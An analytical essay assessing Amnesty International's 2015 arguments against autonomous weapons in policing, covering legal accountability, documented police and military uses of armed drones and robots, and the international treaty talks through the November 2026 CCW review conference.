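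Amnesty argues that autonomous weapons would defeat this system. Nobody can bring a machine to justice. Programmers, manufacturers and commanders could stand trial, but Amnesty says none of them could reasonably foresee how the weapon would react in a given situation. Superior officers could not prevent its unlawful acts or reprimand it, and victims would not receive full reparation.

Human Rights Watch's *Mind the Gap* (2015), published days before Amnesty's report, sets out the legal argument in detail. A crime normally requires both a prohibited act and a guilty state of mind, and a machine has no state of mind. Anyone who deployed a weapon intending to kill civilians would be guilty, but someone who failed to foresee the killing would probably not be liable under international criminal law. Commanders can also be guilty of failing to prevent or punish their subordinates' crimes, but only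 if a subordinate committed a crime and the commander knew or had reason to know of it. It is unclear whether one robot's mistake would put commanders on notice about every robot with the same software.

Suppose the car-park drone shocks the man while he is laying down his knife, and he is badly hurt. The police commander could not have foreseen that particular mistake but may well have known that the drone sometimes confuses surrender with attack. Many national legal systems punish people who cause serious harm through recklessness or gross negligence, even if they did not foresee exactly how it would happen. Amnesty's claim that these weapons are unpredictable would help the prosecutor, because a commander who knew of the danger could hardly claim to be surprised by the harm.

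Human Rights Watch accepts that negligence could in principle support a civil claim but expects most claims to fail. Some of its reasons apply mainly to war. American law protects the government from claims over combat and over harm in foreign countries, but neither exception would cover city police working in their own streets. The injured man might still need costly experts to show that the software was defective, and the operator and the programmer could each blame the other.

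The gap is harder to deny when the drone was well tested. If it had passed independent tests and made thousands of correct decisions before this one, the commander was probably not reckless, and the programmer may not have been negligent either. A thorough review can therefore make a later prosecution harder, because official approval is evidence that using the weapon was reasonable. A human officer who makes an honest and reasonable mistake is often not convicted either, but can be required to justify the decision. Nobody decided to shock this man, so no one can be required to justify that decision as the officer would.

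Lawyers also disagree about whether the machine is more like a soldier or a weapon. If it is like a soldier, there is no direct culprit and the rules on commanders do not fit. Human Rights Watch reports that some lawyers prefer to compare it to an ordinary weapon used by an operator, but replies that this makes little difference because the operator would probably not have foreseen the harm. The weapon comparison seems better for police, who choose a drone, set its limits and launch it, and who may commit a crime if they do so recklessly. According to the United Nations transcript of the September 2026 talks, Peru and Mozambique insisted that responsibility cannot pass to machines, which is sensible but does not settle which person a court should hold responsible.

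### Redress without a culprit

Amnesty overstates its case when it concludes that the duty to provide full reparation "could not be met". A state can owe reparation even if no individual is guilty, and Human Rights Watch concedes that responsibility could be assigned to the state "relatively easily". The state could compensate the injured man, pay for his treatment, apologise, and withdraw or correct every copy of the drone. But it could not identify anyone guilty of injuring him, and this matters most for the gravest violations, which international law requires states to prosecute.

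Human Rights Watch considers a no-fault scheme like those for vaccine injuries, under which victims would only have to prove that the weapon harmed them. It doubts that many governments would agree to one, and argues that payment without blame does little to deter abuse or recognise the victim as wronged. This probably underrates the effect of money, since a police force that had to pay for every wrongful shock from a drone would have a reason to stop using it. Policing standards also suggest a way to make victims' claims easier to prove. Under UN Human Rights guidance, the state is presumed responsible for a death in custody unless it proves otherwise. Legislators could extend that presumption to injuries from autonomous weapons, which would address much of Amnesty's concern about redress but not its concern about punishment.

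Machine records could also help. A drone can store its camera footage, how it classified the man and when it fired, and these records may be more reliable than an officer's memory. According to the United Nations transcript, the United Kingdom told the September 2026 meeting that "traceable" generally refers to the ability to reconstruct the data and "decision logic" behind an AI system's output. But Human Rights Watch warned in 2025 that AI may reach its decisions through an opaque "black box" process. Investigators might then learn from the log that the drone classified the man as an attacker, but not why. Footage of him surrendering could be enough for compensation, but finding out who was at fault would probably also require the manufacturer's test records, which investigators would need the power to demand.

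### The drone strikes in Pakistan

Amnesty supported its argument with US drone strikes in Pakistan, which it had examined in a 2013 report. It had found secrecy and restricted access to the affected areas, and the US administration would not explain the legal basis for individual attacks. Amnesty called repeatedly for independent investigations into the killings it had documented, but by April 2015 none had begun. It blamed the lack of accountability partly on the distance between the people who decide on a strike and the killing itself, and argued that autonomy would add to that distance.

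People controlled those drones, however, and Amnesty says there was "a direct line of responsibility", so human control does not guarantee an investigation. Secrecy and a lack of political will explain the failure to investigate at least as well as distance does, and Amnesty does not compare the strikes with killings by troops on the ground, which might separate these causes. Autonomy could still make matters worse by letting a government blame a malfunction. But a government willing to withhold the facts about a strike its own staff ordered could also withhold a machine's logs, and a ban on autonomous weapons would not make it investigate the strikes that people control.

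## Have police gained such weapons, and have states banned them?

Amnesty International's third issue concerns semi-autonomous weapons that companies were already advertising in 2015. Its table lists seven such systems, which Amnesty treated as a sign of what would follow.

| System | Maker and country | Weapons it could carry | Automation and control |
|---|---|---|---|
| ShadowHawk | Vanguard Defense Industries, US | Shotgun, grenade launchers, long-range Taser | Drone whose avionics had semi-autonomous and fully autonomous functions |
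| RiotBot | TechnoRobot, Spain | Pepperball launchers | Robot for riots, prisons and police raids |
| V-series | Combined Systems, US | 10, 20 or 30 tubes for "non-lethal" 40 mm munitions | Launcher that could sit on an unmanned ground vehicle |
| Guardium | G-NIUS, Israel | Lethal and less-lethal weapons | Vehicle that patrolled set routes and reacted to events by itself; remote-operated weapons |
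| FireStorm FURY | MetalStorm, US | Multi-barrel launcher, lethal and less-lethal | Fired by a crew or a remote operator |
| Lynx | Jordan Electronic Logistics Support, Jordan | M16 rifle, machine guns, rocket-propelled grenades | Military robot with predefined missions or remote guidance |
| AB2K | MSI Delivery Systems, US | Tear gas, pepper and other irritants | Dispenser for vehicles, drones or walls; worked from up to four miles away |

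Most of this information came from the manufacturers' websites and their brochures from arms fairs, mainly the 2009 Milipol fair, plus photographs of two of the systems. Such material shows what a company hoped to sell, which may differ from what police bought. The table mentions only one sale to police, of a ShadowHawk in Texas. A 2011 news article said that the Montgomery County sheriff's office would at first use it only for surveillance, and the maker's website said these systems were not available to police. Metal Storm went into administration in 2012, three years before Amnesty listed its launcher.

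The table is also weak evidence of autonomy. Amnesty's conclusion gives the ShadowHawk as an example of a police weapon with "fully autonomous functions", but in the table that phrase describes its avionics, the electronics that fly the aircraft. A drone that can fly itself does not necessarily choose whom to shoot, and Amnesty says elsewhere that people directly controlled targeting and firing in all these systems. The Guardium came closer to autonomy, since it could respond to unexpected events on patrol, but people operated its weapons remotely.

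### Two forecasts and what happened

Based on this evidence, Amnesty expected autonomous weapons developed for war to spread to policing. It also thought it was "only a matter of time" before the semi-autonomous systems became fully autonomous. It gave no dates, so the second forecast is hard to prove wrong. In the more than eleven years since, police forces have used or considered enough armed machines to show the general trend.

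The best-known case came in July 2016, fifteen months after the report. A gunman in Dallas, Texas, killed five police officers and then held out in a college building. When negotiations failed, the police chief, David Brown, approved a plan to use a bomb-disposal robot carrying about a pound of plastic explosive. Officers steered the robot in and detonated the explosive, killing the gunman. It was probably the first time American police had killed someone with a robot. Police had improvised the weapon from equipment they already owned for another purpose, so a rule against buying armed robots would not have prevented the killing.

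Tear-gas drones fit the first forecast better. In March 2018 Israeli forces began using human-operated drones to drop tear gas on Palestinian demonstrators near the Gaza fence. This raised the legal problem that Amnesty had identified. Israel treated the protests as part of its conflict with Hamas, while a UN commission of inquiry concluded in 2019 that they were civilian demonstrations, to which the rules on policing applied. In February 2024 police in the Indian state of Haryana dropped tear gas from drones on farmers marching towards Delhi, with officers deciding when to release it.

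The gravest case is in Haiti, where security forces working with private contractors began attacking gangs in Port-au-Prince in March 2025 with small drones carrying explosives. These drones, too, were under human control. The strikes have killed hundreds of people, and one in September 2025 killed at least eight children. In October 2025 the UN human rights chief, Volker Türk, said that most of the strikes probably violated human rights law.

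Other plans met resistance. In June 2022, days after a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas, the Taser manufacturer Axon announced that it would develop a Taser-armed drone to stop such attacks. A human operator would have decided whether to fire. Most of the company's ethics board resigned, and Axon paused the project. That November San Francisco's board of supervisors voted 8–3 to let police use robots to kill in extreme situations, with senior officers authorising each use. The supervisors reversed the decision a week later after public protests. But in 2025 Florida funded trials of a Texas company's drones for schools. Remote pilots would fly the drones at an attacker, and the drones can fire pepper rounds.

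The forecast that armed drones and robots would spread to policing has therefore come partly true. Police and other security forces have used them against people on several continents, though most police forces have not. The forecast that these weapons would become autonomous has not come true in policing. There is no well-documented case of a police force using a weapon that selected a person and fired without a human decision. Police do not always disclose what they use, so this does not prove it has never happened.

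The closest example may be a pair of gun turrets that the Israeli army installed in the occupied West Bank. The Associated Press reported in November 2022 that the turrets could fire tear gas, stun grenades and sponge-tipped bullets at Palestinian protesters, and that they used AI to track targets. A soldier with a remote control still decided whether to fire. The turrets are semi-autonomous weapons under Amnesty's definition, but their operator does much less than the RiotBot's did, because software now does much of the aiming. Removing the soldier would be a small technical step but a much larger political one, judging by the strong objections in San Francisco to robots that officers would have controlled throughout.

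The part of the forecast about war is closer to coming true. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that, according to activists, drones able to strike targets independently have been used in a few conflict zones but are not yet widespread. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) names Ukraine as one of the places where militaries are deploying autonomous weapons. If these weapons reach police the way surveillance drones did, Amnesty's second forecast has yet to be tested.

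### Rules for police

The UN Human Rights Committee has addressed these weapons in two of its general comments, which explain how it interprets the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. In General Comment 36, from 2018, it set the condition that states first establish that the weapons respect the right to life. The committee was concerned that the weapons lack human compassion and judgement, and that it may be unclear who is legally responsible for what they do.

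General Comment 37, from 2020, is stricter but covers only assemblies such as protests. It bans police from using fully autonomous weapons at an assembly if the weapons could apply lethal force to participants without meaningful human intervention once deployed. The rule makes no exception for a weapon that has passed its tests. It would cover a drone with a shotgun used against demonstrators, but it does not clearly cover the car-park drone, because electric-shock darts are not meant to kill. Demonstrators would have to argue that the darts can still be lethal. The man with the knife could not use the rule, because he is not taking part in an assembly. His lawyers would have to argue under General Comment 36 that the darts endangered his life, or rely on the general standards for police use of force.

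General comments interpret a treaty that binds more than 170 countries, though the comments themselves are not binding. The International Court of Justice said in 2010 that it should give the committee's interpretations "great weight". A government that used lethal autonomous weapons against protesters would struggle to argue that it was complying with the covenant. It could still dispute the committee's reading, and the committee could not force it to stop.

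General Comment 37 is limited to lethal force, but it is still the closest any UN body has come to Amnesty's position on police. Christof Heyns probably influenced it more than the 2015 report did. After leaving his post as the UN's expert on unlawful killings, he joined the committee and led the drafting of the comment. In a 2016 joint report on the management of assemblies, he and another UN expert, Maina Kiai, had already recommended prohibiting autonomous weapons without meaningful human control. Amnesty took much of its argument from Heyns's earlier work, so its report and the comment would likely be similar even if nobody on the committee had read Amnesty's report. Amnesty may have helped to keep the subject under discussion, but there is no clear evidence that its report changed the text.

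American states have mostly regulated whether police may arm drones and have paid little attention to who or what decides to fire. In 2015, North Dakota prohibited lethal weapons on police drones. The bill's sponsor had wanted to prohibit all weapons, but legislators narrowed it after lobbying on behalf of the police, which left room for Tasers and tear gas. Amnesty wanted to close this gap by dropping the word "lethal". Illinois closed it in 2023 with a law that prohibits both lethal and non-lethal weapons on police drones.

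A law like Illinois's bans autonomous armed drones without mentioning autonomy, and it is easy to enforce because anyone can see whether a drone carries a weapon. It does not cover ground robots. A 2021 California law instead requires police to get approval from their local elected body for military equipment, including drones and ground robots, which is why San Francisco's supervisors had to vote in public on robots that could kill. There is no sign that Amnesty's report influenced any of these laws.

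### From a ban to a two-part treaty

Amnesty's main demand in 2015 was a ban on all autonomous weapons, which its allies in the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots also wanted. According to CIVICUS Lens' *Killer robots*, the campaign now favours a two-tiered approach that combines prohibitions with regulations. Amnesty took the same approach in its 2024 submission, and weapons that target people were among those it would ban.

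The change brought the campaign close to the Red Cross, which has recommended a similar mix since 2021. It also avoided outlawing systems that automatically shoot down incoming rockets. Many governments already own these and were unlikely to sign a treaty that banned them. The narrower demand loses little for policing, provided that the treaty applies to police at all.

The campaign had less success with the forum. In 2018 governments were still discussing options in Geneva, and an Amnesty researcher told Euronews (2018) that weapons technology was "far outpacing international law". The CCW's review conference in December 2021 also ended without negotiations. Afterwards Amnesty International UK reported that campaigners thought a separate process might be necessary. It pointed to the treaties on landmines and cluster munitions, which supportive states had negotiated outside the CCW. By then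 68 countries were calling for a legal instrument.

The UN General Assembly offered another route. It decides by vote, so one country cannot block a decision, and the CCW's exclusion of riots and similar disturbances does not apply to it. Its first resolution on autonomous weapons, in December 2023, affirmed that human rights law applies to them alongside the law of war. The resolution led to a request for views from governments and organisations, which Amnesty answered in 2024 with a submission on policing, and then to informal consultations in New York in May 2025. Common Dreams reported that an Amnesty adviser told the meeting it was time to "negotiate and adopt a treaty".

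But the Assembly has not turned this into a rule about police, and has mostly encouraged the CCW to finish its work. In November 2025 the Assembly's First Committee, which handles disarmament, adopted another resolution by 156 votes to 5, with 8 abstentions. According to Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025), the resolution called on the CCW to complete the elements of an instrument with a view to future negotiations, and listed dangers including an arms race, miscalculation, and weapons reaching non-state groups.

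Amnesty had asked the Human Rights Council to stay engaged with the subject, and the Council returned to it in 2022. However, its resolution dealt with the human rights effects of new technology "in the military domain", which leaves out policing, the part of the problem Amnesty had wanted it to examine.

### The experts' text

A group of government experts under the CCW, which had been drafting elements of a possible instrument since 2024, adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. It is doubtful that the text covers police. A late draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), describes a lethal autonomous weapon system as one that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention. The words limiting this description to the scope of the CCW are in square brackets, which suggests that states had not yet agreed on them. The draft never mentions policing,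 protests or human rights law. Its main duties come from the law of war, such as distinguishing civilians from combatants, and it recommends restricting the weapons to military objects. These provisions give police no guidance on decisions such as whether to use tear gas on a crowd.

Some of the wording was more open. Human judgement and control had to ensure compliance with "international law, in particular IHL" (international humanitarian law), and a lawyer could argue that this includes human rights law. The group's Dutch chair described the final version more narrowly. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting in September 2026, records the chair presenting a definition "within the framework of the CCW" and a requirement of control to ensure compliance with the law "applicable in armed conflict". On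 that description, the text does not cover ordinary policing.

On less-lethal weapons, the December draft was closer to Amnesty's view. It kept the word "lethal" in the name but said a system could still qualify if it could be used only to injure people or damage objects. A drone with shock darts might well qualify. This matches what Amnesty and Heyns had argued since 2014, but nothing in the draft shows that it came from them, and armies have their own reasons for wanting clarity about weapons that disable vehicles or equipment.

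Even supporters of the final text were disappointed. Austria told the September meeting that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute and that states had deleted important paragraphs. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress but was a sufficient basis for negotiations. Türkiye, however, stated for the record that the elements created no new legal obligations, according to another United Nations transcript.

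### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 parties met in Geneva from 16 to 21 November 2026 to decide what to do with the text. Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding treaty. By early September, more than 70 states had endorsed the experts' work as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). During the conference, Stop Killer Robots counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to negotiating one.

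This was not enough under the consensus rule. Jurist reported that the United States preferred voluntary norms, while Russia raised procedural objections and maintained that the law of war already covered the weapons. Russia had said in September that it saw no convincing case for new restrictions and thought autonomous weapons could reduce harm. It accepted the need for human control but wanted each state to choose the form of that control. It also opposed moving the discussion out of the CCW, where it has a veto.

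The compromise gives the experts two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. States will decide afterwards whether it will be a binding protocol or a non-binding framework. The Swiss president of the conference, Julien Thöni, called this a significant step forward. His description is defensible, since the group now has to draft an instrument and not just its elements, but the compromise commits no government to accepting any limit on its weapons. Stop Killer Robots called the mandate "watered-down", and the ICRC (2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate to negotiate binding rules.

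The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) recommends in a working paper that those rules prohibit weapons that target people and restrict the remaining systems to objects that are military by nature. ABC News' *UN and Red Cross step up call for international rules* reported that, in a joint statement before the conference, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general described "the autonomous targeting of humans by machines" as a moral red line. That red line would make as much sense for a police force as for an army, but the working paper is about protecting people affected by armed conflict.

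Amnesty's latest public demands have moved in the same direction. Four days before the conference, its German section published *Menschenrechtsorganisationen fordern weltweites Abkommen zum Umgang mit autonomen Waffen* (2026), a joint appeal with Human Rights Watch and Stop Killer Robots for negotiations on binding international rules. The appeal warns of unlawful killings, biased algorithms and a lack of accountability, as Amnesty had when discussing police weapons. But it stresses the danger to civilians and combatants, and Julia Duchrow, who heads the German section, urged states to act before the weapons became established in military practice.

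This emphasis is understandable in an appeal to a conference on the law of war. It also means that policing, which set Amnesty's 2015 report apart, has little place in the main negotiations. The convention appears to allow protocols that apply outside armed conflict, so the experts could still propose one, but they will start in 2027 from a text that seems to contain no rule for police.
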